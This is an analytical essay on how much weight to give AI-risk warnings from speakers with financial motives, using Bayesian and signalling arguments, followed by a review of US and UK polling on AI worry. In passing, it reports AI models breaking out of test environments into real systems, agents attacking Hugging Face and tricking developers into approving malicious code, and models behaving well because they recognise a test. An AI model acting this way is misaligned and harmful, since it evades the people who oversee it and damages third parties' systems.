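Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes this more exact. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, apply it to arguments from speakers who differ in reliability. For a warning, the rule is:

*Odds of danger after the warning = odds before it × (probability of the warning if the danger is real ÷ probability of the warning if it is not)*

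Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a fairly careful speaker would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it were not. The speaker's warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing it should triple the listener's odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. A warning from a speaker who would warn with probability 0.9 in either case should leave the listener's estimate at 10%.

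| Speaker (invented figures) | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Chance of danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly careful | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Would warn either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Has strong reasons to keep quiet | 0.2 | 0.01 | 69% |
| Warns mainly when there is no danger | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4% |

If Anthropic would warn about AI whatever the facts were, because warnings attract investors, its warnings are not evidence for or against the danger. A listener who had other reasons to think the chance of harm was 10% should still think so.

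A warning is evidence of safety only if the speaker is more likely to give it when there is no danger. A company with a dangerous product might hide the danger, as tobacco companies did, while a company with a harmless one might boast that it was dangerously powerful. But a critic would need evidence that AI companies behave this way, beyond the fact that they make money.

A sincere warning can also be uninformative. Coxon came across Nick Bostrom's book at school. If he would have feared AI whatever he saw at work, his warning adds no evidence to what the book already offers, however honest he is. His testimony is useful to the extent that his years at OpenAI and Anthropic could have reassured him and did not. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) similarly separates trustworthiness, the intention to give accurate information,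 from expertise, the ability to do so. Losing money can be evidence of a speaker's trustworthiness but not of their expertise.

Warnings from several people add up only if each person judged the evidence separately. With three careful speakers like the one in the table, the chance of danger would rise from 10% to 25%, then 50%, then 75%. If the second and third simply repeated the first, the chance would stay at 25%. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) describes an extreme case, a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so counting them is pointless. The warnings from Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who were colleagues at Anthropic, fall somewhere between complete dependence and full independence.

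### What a chief executive's essay can convey

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without expense or penalty and that listeners can't verify. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants something different.

In one simple model, the level of a danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a government wants its response to match that level. A company knows the level but wants the response to be 0.1 stronger. If the government believed exact figures, the company would add 0.1 to each, so the government can't trust them. The company can still honestly say whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The government would respond to "below" with 0.15 and to "above" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the danger is exactly 0.3,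 the company wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. It prefers the weaker response when the danger is lower than that and the stronger one when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie. But if the company wanted a response at least 0.25 too strong, the government could learn nothing from what it said.

Most of what Amodei writes in his essays is cheap talk in this sense. Readers shouldn't rely much on the exact figure when he puts the chance of things going very badly at 25%, but they might still learn from it that he thinks the danger is large. How much they learn depends on what he wants, and it is unclear whether his interests favor overstating the danger or understating it. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) describes talk of danger as an effective message for fundraising but "a scary pitch to consumers", and cites an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters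 viewed AI positively. An executive who mainly needs customers would have reason to play the danger down.

A promise in an essay is better evidence of the writer's sincerity than a forecast if other people can check whether the writer keeps it. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside every frontier AI company, and those evaluators will know whether Anthropic shows them what they ask to see.

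### Resignations, confessions and securities filings

An act can be more convincing than words if an insincere person would not find it worth doing. The economist Michael Spence developed this idea of a costly signal in 1973, using education as his example. Suppose a degree raises lifetime pay by $100,000, and getting it takes money and effort worth $75,000 for an able student and $150,000 for a weaker one. Only able students will get the degree, so employers can use it to identify them even if the course taught nothing.

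Resigning before shares vest works in a similar way. The shares are worth the same to a sincere person and an insincere one, but someone who believes the work could help to kill everyone also wants to stop doing it, so he has more reason to leave. An insincere person would need some other reward. Fame could be one, and Coxon became famous, though he could hardly have expected 142 million views. Axios points out that other AI researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first and presumably already owned their shares. Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which weakens his case against the company. Someone who only wanted attention would probably have left that out.

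American courts usually refuse to hear second-hand statements, but they make an exception for some that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true. The closest examples in AI are the companies' reports of their own accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to Fortune (2026), and both paused some of their evaluations. Such an admission invites lawsuits and investigations, though it could also advertise how capable the models are. The victims might have spoken up anyway, but that is also a reason to believe the companies, because outsiders could have contradicted a false account.

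A warning in a securities filing is much weaker evidence, because companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of. A careful lawyer would mention extinction whether the chance was one in ten or one in a million, so Anthropic's mention of it in its prospectus should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk. Statements in a filing about what has already happened are stronger evidence, because American courts have let investors sue companies for describing a risk as hypothetical after it had come true.

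### The interests of people who deny the risk

People who say that AI is safe often have money at stake too. Jensen Huang, who compared AI to a microwave oven, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use. The worldwide limit on chips that David Krueger has in mind would cut Nvidia's sales. Marc Andreessen, a major donor to the campaign against strict regulation, invests in AI start-ups. David Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, an investment firm that has backed AI companies. Critics who consider extinction a fantasy can also profit from saying so. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna wrote the book *The AI Con*, though its royalties are tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue.

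The same calculation applies to people with strong reasons to keep quiet, such as Huang, who fit the third row of the table. If Huang did warn of disaster, a listener's estimate of the chance of danger would rise from 10% to 69%. If he doesn't, it falls only to about 8%, because he would probably have said nothing alarming even if the danger were real. A listener who ignores Amodei because he sells AI, and therefore largely ignores Huang because he sells chips, ends up close to the original 10%.

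Price adds that people have a reason to discredit anyone whose warning threatens their interests. He regards attacks on the motives of those who give warnings as noise, which good institutions filter out unless it bears on the warning's credibility. *Nature*'s editors did not follow this principle when they compared talk of AI doom to "a magician's sleight of hand". But motives do bear on credibility when only insiders can check a claim, so a government can't filter out everything Price calls noise.

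### How audiences judge speakers with a motive

Psychologists have studied for decades how people judge speakers who seem to have a stake in what they say. In a 1978 experiment, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken had people read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment. Readers who believed he had given it to a business audience found him more sincere and more persuasive than those who believed he had given it to people who already cared about the environment. They seem to have reasoned that someone who tells an audience something unwelcome probably means it. A textbook from Lumen Learning applies the finding to paid expert witnesses and celebrities in advertisements, whose claims people may discount.

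The finding implies that people who assume warnings drive customers away will see an AI executive who gives them as unusually honest, while people who have read that fear helps sell AI will discount what he says. Critics who call the warnings marketing may therefore make them less persuasive, whether or not the criticism is accurate.

However, audiences use some judgement when they hear personal attacks. In *Because Hitler did it!*, Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012) ran three experiments on the argument that an idea is bad because Hitler favoured it, and found that people's judgements responded to factors that matter under Bayes' theorem. In *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, people were also very sensitive to whether an attack on a speaker was relevant to the claim.

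*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) examines how people also judge speakers by what they say. Madsen and colleagues used a model in which a reliable speaker tells the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance of danger and a 50% chance that a speaker is reliable. A warning raises the listener's estimate of the danger to 25% but lowers the estimate that the speaker is reliable to 17%, because the listener thought the warning improbable. If a second independent speaker agrees, the first one's estimated reliability recovers to 33%, and a third brings it back to 50%. Participants' trust fell and recovered in the same way, then fell again when they learned that the speakers shared a background. A sceptic who hears Amodei predict disaster can therefore reasonably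 become a little more worried about AI while trusting Amodei much less.

Trusted speakers aren't always more persuasive. Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978), in *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, found that high credibility could help, hurt or make no difference, and that the audience's initial opinion mattered. Distrust may also fade. Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested the "sleeper effect", in which people at first discount a message because they suspect the speaker's motives, but later remember the message and forget who gave it. Later researchers have found the effect only under certain conditions, but it could lead someone who distrusts AI executives to eventually share their fears.

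The best evidence on whether citing AI executives' worries persuades people comes from focus groups. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes tests in which groups of liberals and conservatives rated scripts about AI risk moment by moment. In late July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced that argument with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. The new script was much more persuasive, and many participants were horrified. Participants also disbelieved many of the miraculous promises in a rival script about AI's benefits.

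These results suggest that an incident persuades sceptical people better than an executive's opinion does. But the two rounds had different participants, Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, and focus groups are too small to represent the country.

A proper experiment would give people the same warning and vary only the speaker. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment close to this, conducted online in April with 635 Chinese adults. Each saw a mock social media post about an AI risk for 40 seconds. The post's source was an AI company, scientists, a government, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI. Participants then rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. The description of the dataset gives no findings. Even a clear difference between the ratings for companies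 and scientists wouldn't show that people suspected a profit motive, since they might think scientists know more.

### Evidence that requires less trust

A speaker's interests are only one of the things a layperson can consider. Goldman also lists the arguments on each side, the agreement of other experts, experts' appraisals of each other, and their track records. He distinguishes claims that only experts can check from claims that outsiders can check too, sometimes only later. The public had to take Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos on trust until outsiders tested the model, and after that the company's motives mattered much less.

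An outside test that a dangerous model would pass as easily as a safe one is no better evidence than a warning from someone who would give it whether or not it was true. Coxon told Axios that models now "know when they're being tested" and think about it. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. A bad result is harder to dismiss, because a model that breaks into another company's computers during a test has really broken into them.

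Published research can also reflect its authors' interests, through the questions they ask and the results they choose to cite. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) analyses the evidence that companies, academics and campaign groups cited in public comments on US rules for AI. More than half of the commenters cited their own work. The study attributes the risk of biased evidence to a small set of organisations that repeatedly cite themselves, rather than to industry as a whole. Experts naturally cite their own research, and rivals can check a published study for mistakes in a way they can't check an executive's private fear. If the data are public, they can also rerun the analysis.

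No test or dataset can directly measure the chance of human extinction. Anyone who argues from a break-in at Hugging Face to a machine that kills everyone must also make claims about what goals future systems will have, how capable they will be and whether people could stop them. Outsiders can examine those claims without knowing who made them or what that person owns.

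## What makes people worry about AI, and whether warnings do it

Psychologists and sociologists have studied for fifty years why people fear some technologies and ignore others, and in most of their explanations warnings play a minor role. Yet people who accuse AI companies and safety advocates of profiting from fear usually assume that the warnings frighten the public. David Sacks blamed advocates' "propaganda money" for Americans' distrust of AI. Forlini (2026), an AI reporter for *Fortune*, wrote that posts like Jacob Coxon's leave people "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next", though she added that this was only her impression.

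### Dread and the unknown

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new each was and how many people it could kill at once. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers reduced most of them to two factors. "Dread risk" combines the potential for catastrophe, a feeling of having no control, and a sense that some people bear the danger while others get the benefits. "Unknown risk" combines being new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science, and slow to do harm.

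Slovic reported in 1987 that the more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' ratings depended much more on how many people a hazard killed each year. Nuclear power scored high both on dread and on how unknown its risks seemed, although it had killed very few Americans.

An AI system that escapes its makers would presumably also score high on both, so the theory predicts that people will fear AI and want strict rules for it even if nobody campaigns against it. This fits the large majorities who want the government to keep AI under human control, and the 51% of adults who told the Quinnipiac University Poll in March 2026 that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

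Unknown risk explains the polls less well. If people worry about AI because it is unfamiliar, they should worry less as they get used to it. But between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who used AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51%, and worry rose too. In March, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. Perhaps people are getting used to chatbots, while the systems they dread remain just as unfamiliar.

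Slovic's factors explain differences between hazards. They can help explain why AI frightens people more than bicycles do, but not why it frightened them more in 2026 than in 2025, or why it frightens Democrats more than Republicans.

### Culture and politics

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people choose what to fear according to the kind of society they want. They argued that people who value equality and distrust big business worry about industrial technology because its dangers discredit corporations, while people who value free markets play down the same dangers because admitting them invites regulation.

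Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, later tested this idea with colleagues. In a 2009 experiment on nanotechnology with about 1,850 Americans, those who received no information had similar views whatever their values. Among those who read a short, balanced account of the risks and benefits, egalitarians saw more danger and individualists saw more benefit. In a 2011 experiment, people judged whether a scientist with excellent credentials was an expert. They were much more likely to say yes if his view on climate change, nuclear waste or guns matched the usual view among people who shared their values.

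If Kahan's results hold for AI, people will be united at first and divide as they learn more, and a warning will mostly persuade people whose values it suits. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* fits this closely. Between 2023 and the latest figures, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same three years of open letters and resignations, so warnings alone can't explain why only liberals became more afraid. Liberals may have found the warnings more believable, or they may have turned against AI because President Trump champions it.

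The theory explains answers to other questions less well. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to prioritize human control of AI, protecting workers and promoting innovation. The parties differ more on limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries, issues they argued about long before AI. In YouGov's poll from around the start of June, 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and egalitarian values seem an unlikely explanation for that.

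### How a warning spreads

The theory most favourable to the critics is the social amplification of risk, which Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues proposed in 1988. They compared news of a danger to a signal that passes through people such as scientists, reporters, campaigners and officials, each of whom can strengthen or weaken it. The signal tends to grow when coverage is heavy, experts disagree, reports are dramatic or the event symbolises something larger. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody directly, but it led to stricter rules and helped turn Americans against nuclear power. Availability cascades are one way amplification can happen.

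On this theory, Coxon's dramatic and much-disputed post, which had more than 150 million views, should have made Americans noticeably more worried. But the theory is hard to test, because if worry had risen, the post would count as amplification, and if it hadn't, Trump and other sceptics could have weakened the signal. Real events can also start the process. TechSpot (2026) attributes some of the growth in fear to AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, took over a German wiki and tried to trick software developers into approving malicious code.

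Google searches suggest that specific tragedies attract more interest than general warnings do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters and the British summit of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. However, searches show curiosity, and people can worry about AI without looking it up.

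### Trust in the people in charge

Most people can't judge for themselves whether a technology is safe, so they go by whether they trust the people who manage it. In a 2000 study, the psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found that people who trusted the authorities saw less risk, but mainly for hazards they knew little about. If the same holds for AI, people who distrust AI companies will worry more, and worry will grow as trust falls.

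Distrust and worry grew together before the warnings of September 2026. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of adults who thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% in April 2025 to 47% in March 2026. The share who thought these leaders did represent their interests stayed at 5%, while the share who didn't know enough to say fell from 54% to 46%. Most of the increase in distrust seems to have come from people who previously had no opinion.

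Other surveys find suspicion of the companies. YouGov (2026) found in February that 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI, and that a majority thought companies were investing too much in it. When YouGov had an AI interviewer ask Americans about AI in an open conversation, 32% brought up corporate responsibility, a theme that includes profit motives and openness.

Pew found that confidence in AI companies was as low in 2026 as in 2024, which makes it harder to attribute the growth in worry to distrust. People who dislike AI for other reasons may also come to distrust the companies that make it.

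Trust also affects how people react to a warning from a company. An executive who says he might lose control of his product gives people who already distrust him another reason to distrust him. A warning could increase worry about AI companies even among people who think the idea of AI causing extinction is nonsense.

### Jobs, bills and experience of AI

The people whose work AI can most easily do don't seem to be the most worried, which would count against the idea that direct experience causes worry. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expected AI to reduce job opportunities, even though chatbots are much better at office work than at manual work. Only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI could make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. YouGov found a similar gap between general and personal expectations around the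 start of June. More people expected AI to be bad for the economy (41%) than good for it (17%), but slightly more expected a positive effect on themselves (37%) than a negative one (35%).

Most of the worry about jobs is therefore about what will happen to other people. People probably get this worry from the news, friends and forecasts, including those of AI executives. Young adults may be an exception, since many are looking for their first job. Gallup found that among adults under 30, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, and the share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%.

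Household bills matter too, at least for data centres. In March, 65% of adults told Quinnipiac they would oppose an AI data centre in their community. Of those, 72% gave electricity costs as part of the reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. So about 47% of all adults would oppose a local data centre partly because of electricity costs. Quinnipiac offered only these three reasons, so other objections could be just as common. People can also oppose a data centre over electricity costs without being afraid of AI.

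### The Seismic Foundation's test of messages

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which warnings people find most compelling. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, using 18 short messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This method forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them rate every message as compelling.

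Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was last or second-to-last in most groups, though it came fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which aims to raise public concern about AI. The others work for a campaign agency and a think tank. They want the public to demand regulation, so they set out to find effective messages rather than to explain why people worry. They found that warnings of mortal danger moved other people least, even though they say early warnings of this kind moved them to act. But the result also suited them, because they were testing a strategy based on everyday harms that their own earlier research supported.

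With only three messages on each theme, one badly written message can sharply lower a theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. The three messages on existential risk may also have been weaker than others the researchers could have written. Because people were comparing messages with each other, a theme could come last even if everyone found it alarming. The paper notes that in various polls around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI.

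The researchers partly explain the poor result with terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death by clinging to their existing beliefs. The evidence for that theory is weaker than they suggest, because Many Labs 4, a large replication of one of its central experiments, did not find the expected effect. The researchers also argue that people underestimate exponential growth, so scenarios in which AI rapidly improves itself feel unrealistic. Their simplest explanation is that nobody has experienced an AI takeover, and people engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own lives.

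### The Harvard event

A talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026, gives some evidence on whether hearing the case for existential risk changes people's minds. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then spent about 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after. They estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded.

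*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate rose from about 50% before the event to about 70% after it, and the average from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same estimate both times, while 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered it. The change was largest among people who knew least about the subject.

| How much they had heard of the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
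|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares wrote the study, so the speaker was assessing his own talk about his own book. They reported the experts' answers and the study's limitations openly, but an independent researcher might have designed the study differently. It had no control group, such as people who heard a talk on another subject and answered the same questions. Some audience members may have raised their estimates to please the speaker or because the people around them seemed alarmed. The second survey came straight after the event, so it did not measure whether the effect faded in the following days.

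The pattern by familiarity is also uncertain. It depends heavily on nine newcomers who raised their estimates. Respondents also reported their familiarity only after the event, and someone who found the talk eye-opening might have underestimated how much they knew beforehand.

Even if the talk caused the whole change, its audience had chosen to spend an hour hearing why AI might kill everyone, while most of Coxon's viewers saw a post in passing. The estimates people gave before the event may be more useful for judging warnings in general. People who had heard a great deal about the arguments gave estimates no higher than those who had heard little. If years of warnings had made this audience afraid, the people who had heard the most should have given higher estimates.

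### Polls before and after Coxon's resignation

Coxon's post on September 8, 2026, was a sudden warning that reached a huge audience, so polls from before and after it offer a rough test of how warnings affect public opinion. Few poll questions are suitable, because comparable long-term opinion data on AI is rare, according to Our World in Data.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
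| AI is developing too fast (YouGov, then AP-NORC) | 63% (July) | 64% (late September) |
| I want more regulation of AI (Navigator) | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) |

The Quinnipiac University Poll is the best comparison because it asked the same question both times, and it found no increase. The margin of error in March was 3.3 percentage points. If September's was similar, the margin for the difference between the two polls is about 4.7 points (the square root of 3.3² + 3.3²). The true change could then range from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three, so a small effect is possible but a large one is unlikely.

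But the question was about daily life, and Coxon was warning about extinction. Someone could read his post, become terrified of what might happen by 2030 and still expect AI to be useful until then. Quinnipiac also found that 80% of adults were concerned about AI in general in March and 73% were concerned about human survival in September, but these were different questions, so comparing the results doesn't show whether concern rose or fell.

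The comparison between YouGov and AP-NORC is less reliable because the pollsters used different methods and wording, and small differences in wording matter a lot. In early May, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, and about three weeks later 65% said so in answer to a similar question. That six-point difference is as large as the change Navigator found across Coxon's resignation, and larger than any other change across it in the table. The two Navigator polls are ten months apart, so the increase could have come at any time after December, including before anyone outside the industry had heard of Coxon.

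YouGov reported after its poll of September 18–21 that concerns were "rising quickly". This may be the best sign of an effect, but the rise could have begun in the spring.

Even a clear jump wouldn't prove that Coxon had caused it, because other events happened around the same time. Hajdari (2026) notes that his resignation followed a summer of AI containment failures and came during a new push in Congress to ban superintelligence. Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days after the post. PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns what may lie* (2026) reports that around September 17, OpenAI announced it had found six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models. A poll at the end of the month measured the combined effect of these events.

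The lack of a jump doesn't prove that the post had no effect. It could have frightened some people while Trump's dismissal of the warnings reassured others. Without the post, worry might have fallen as the summer's incidents faded from the news. Many of the people most likely to believe Coxon were probably worried already, so their answers could hardly change.

Researchers would need to compare people who saw the warning with similar people who didn't. If a pollster was interviewing a random sample of Americans on September 8, it could compare answers from just before the post with answers from just after it, when little else had changed. Interviewing the same people again would also help. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) comes from a panel of about 1,300 Americans who answered questions in February and March and again in June and July. If Annenberg questioned them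 a third time, it could check whether worry rose more among those who had heard of Coxon than among those who hadn't. People who follow AI news differ from people who don't, but the earlier answers would show how worried each group already was.

### How much of the worry comes from warnings

No survey can measure exactly how much each cause contributes to Americans' worry about AI, because the causes overlap. For example, a person may fear for her job partly because of Amodei's warning that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. But critics mostly complain about warnings of catastrophe, which seem to explain only a small part of general worry about AI.

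The strongest evidence for this is that much of the recent increase in worry came before the loudest warnings. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, before Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos and before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The share who expected fewer job opportunities rose more over the same period, from 56% to 70%.

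Britain had a similar increase. The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) found that the share of adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI was 26% in November 2023, 25% in August 2024 and 38% in June 2026. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared during the week of warnings in September, but the increase in the official figures had started months earlier.

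Warnings of catastrophe also appeared in those earlier months. The Future of Life Institute published its statement on superintelligence in October 2025, and Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026. Gallup's figures also give the critics some support. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was high in 2023, when the open letters were in the news. It fell by 2025, after Altman and Amodei had become more optimistic in public, and rose again in 2026. But ChatGPT was also new and strange in 2023, and adults under 30 were less negative that year than in 2025 or 2026, which fits their growing pessimism about jobs better than it fits the timing of the warnings.

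Few people who say they are worried about AI seem to expect a catastrophe. In YouGov's poll from around the start of June, 22% agreed with Yudkowsky's claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 50% disagreed. A person could reject that claim and still think extinction is possible, as most of the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival probably do. But the mere possibility of a disaster is unlikely to be the main reason 53% expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In YouGov's open-ended interviews in Britain, 32% of people mentioned misuse, such as fraud and deepfakes, and 26% mentioned ethics and fairness.

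Expected job losses are probably the largest cause of the increase in worry since 2025, followed by distrust of AI companies. Both rose sharply in Quinnipiac's polls, and people often mention both when explaining their concerns. Electricity prices probably do more to turn people against data centres than to make them afraid of AI. Personal experience of AI at work seems to explain little, except perhaps among the young.

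Warnings matter much more for the fear of extinction. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading even a few headlines about existential risk made people rate it as more serious, at least for a few minutes. Nobody learns that machines might wipe out humanity from using a chatbot at work, so people must get the idea elsewhere, such as from a warning, a news report or a film. In a May 2023 poll, more than three years before Coxon resigned, most Americans already believed that AI threatened humanity.

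## How firm the public's opinions are

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults in October 2025 and found that 53% thought AI was very or somewhat likely to destroy humanity, but only 47% expected it to have a mostly negative effect on humanity. At least 6% of respondents must therefore have thought that AI would probably destroy humanity without expecting its effect to be mostly negative.

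Public opinion on AI is firm on some questions and unsettled on others. Safety advocates often cite polls as a mandate, and the AI Policy Institute called its June 2026 survey *The AI Safety Majority*. Others think most people haven't made up their minds. Jerusalem Demsas, who edits the magazine *The Argument*, said of public opinion on AI that "nothing is stable or stagnant".

### How a poll can create an opinion

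People often answer questions about things they have never considered. In a 1980 study, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. The research organisation Rethink Priorities, which polled 2,444 Americans about AI in April 2023, warned that questions on such a new and complicated subject may produce "pseudo-opinions" of this kind.

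Offering people a "not sure" option reduces the problem. Yahoo/YouGov did so when it asked about AI's overall effect on humanity, and 13% chose it. It offered no such option when it asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity, so people with no idea had to say likely or unlikely. In the same set of questions, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% must have called both likely. These people may have taken "somewhat likely" to mean "could well happen". If so, the 53% who called it likely that AI would destroy humanity did not all expect it to happen.

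The habit of agreeing with whatever a pollster suggests can also produce contradictory answers. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, asked people whether they supported each of several approaches to AI. Among those who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, the most popular approach, so some of them must have supported both.

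Opt-in panels include some people who click through surveys carelessly to collect the payment. When the Pew Research Center tested one such panel in 2022, 12% of respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. If a tenth of a sample answered a yes-or-no question at random, a view that 5% of people really hold would appear to have 9.5% support, and one that 86% hold would appear to have about 82%. Careless answers can therefore nearly double the apparent support for a rare opinion, but they can't create a large majority.

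### Fear of extinction in different words

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction from AI range from 4% to 73%, depending on the question. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters. YouGov asked about technology in general in March 2026.

| Question | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
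| Likely that AI will destroy humanity at some point | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 53% |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | YouGov, March 2026 | 41% |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |
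| AI is the single most likely cause of human extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |

Rethink Priorities points out that "concerned" could describe how likely people think extinction is, how bad they think it would be, or how anxious they feel. A question with no deadline also lets people imagine the very distant future. Shortly before Rethink Priorities ran its poll, YouGov asked about extinction from AI without a deadline, and 44% called it very or somewhat likely. The two pollsters offered different answer options, so the deadlines in Rethink Priorities' poll may not explain the whole difference between their results.

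These results are more consistent than they look. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in September that about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Most Americans seem unwilling to dismiss the possibility, but far fewer expect it to happen.

How a pollster describes AI may affect the answers as much as the question does. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm, while Rethink Priorities found 48% a few months later. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people picture something frightening. The two polls also offered different answer choices, and 46% of Monmouth's respondents chose equal amounts of good and harm.

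### Questions with an alternative or a cost

Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the alternative. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% did. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Advocates and opponents of a ban could both cite this survey truthfully.

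The answers a poll offers can also change which one comes first. Balara reported that Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI. The technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%, but the three government answers add up to 61%. When the AI Policy Institute offered only two options, 62% preferred standards led by the government to standards led by companies, so voters in the two polls probably wanted much the same thing.

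In the same Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred caution even when the alternative was keeping up with China. In the AP-NORC poll, people rated each goal separately. About eight in ten thought it highly important to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half thought the same of competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders. So at least a quarter of adults must have rated both goals highly, and their answers don't show which they would give up.

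Even the Fox News question was fairly easy to answer, because voters could choose caution while believing that the United States would stay ahead of China anyway. A harder question would be whether they would still want to go slowly if that meant China built the most powerful AI first.

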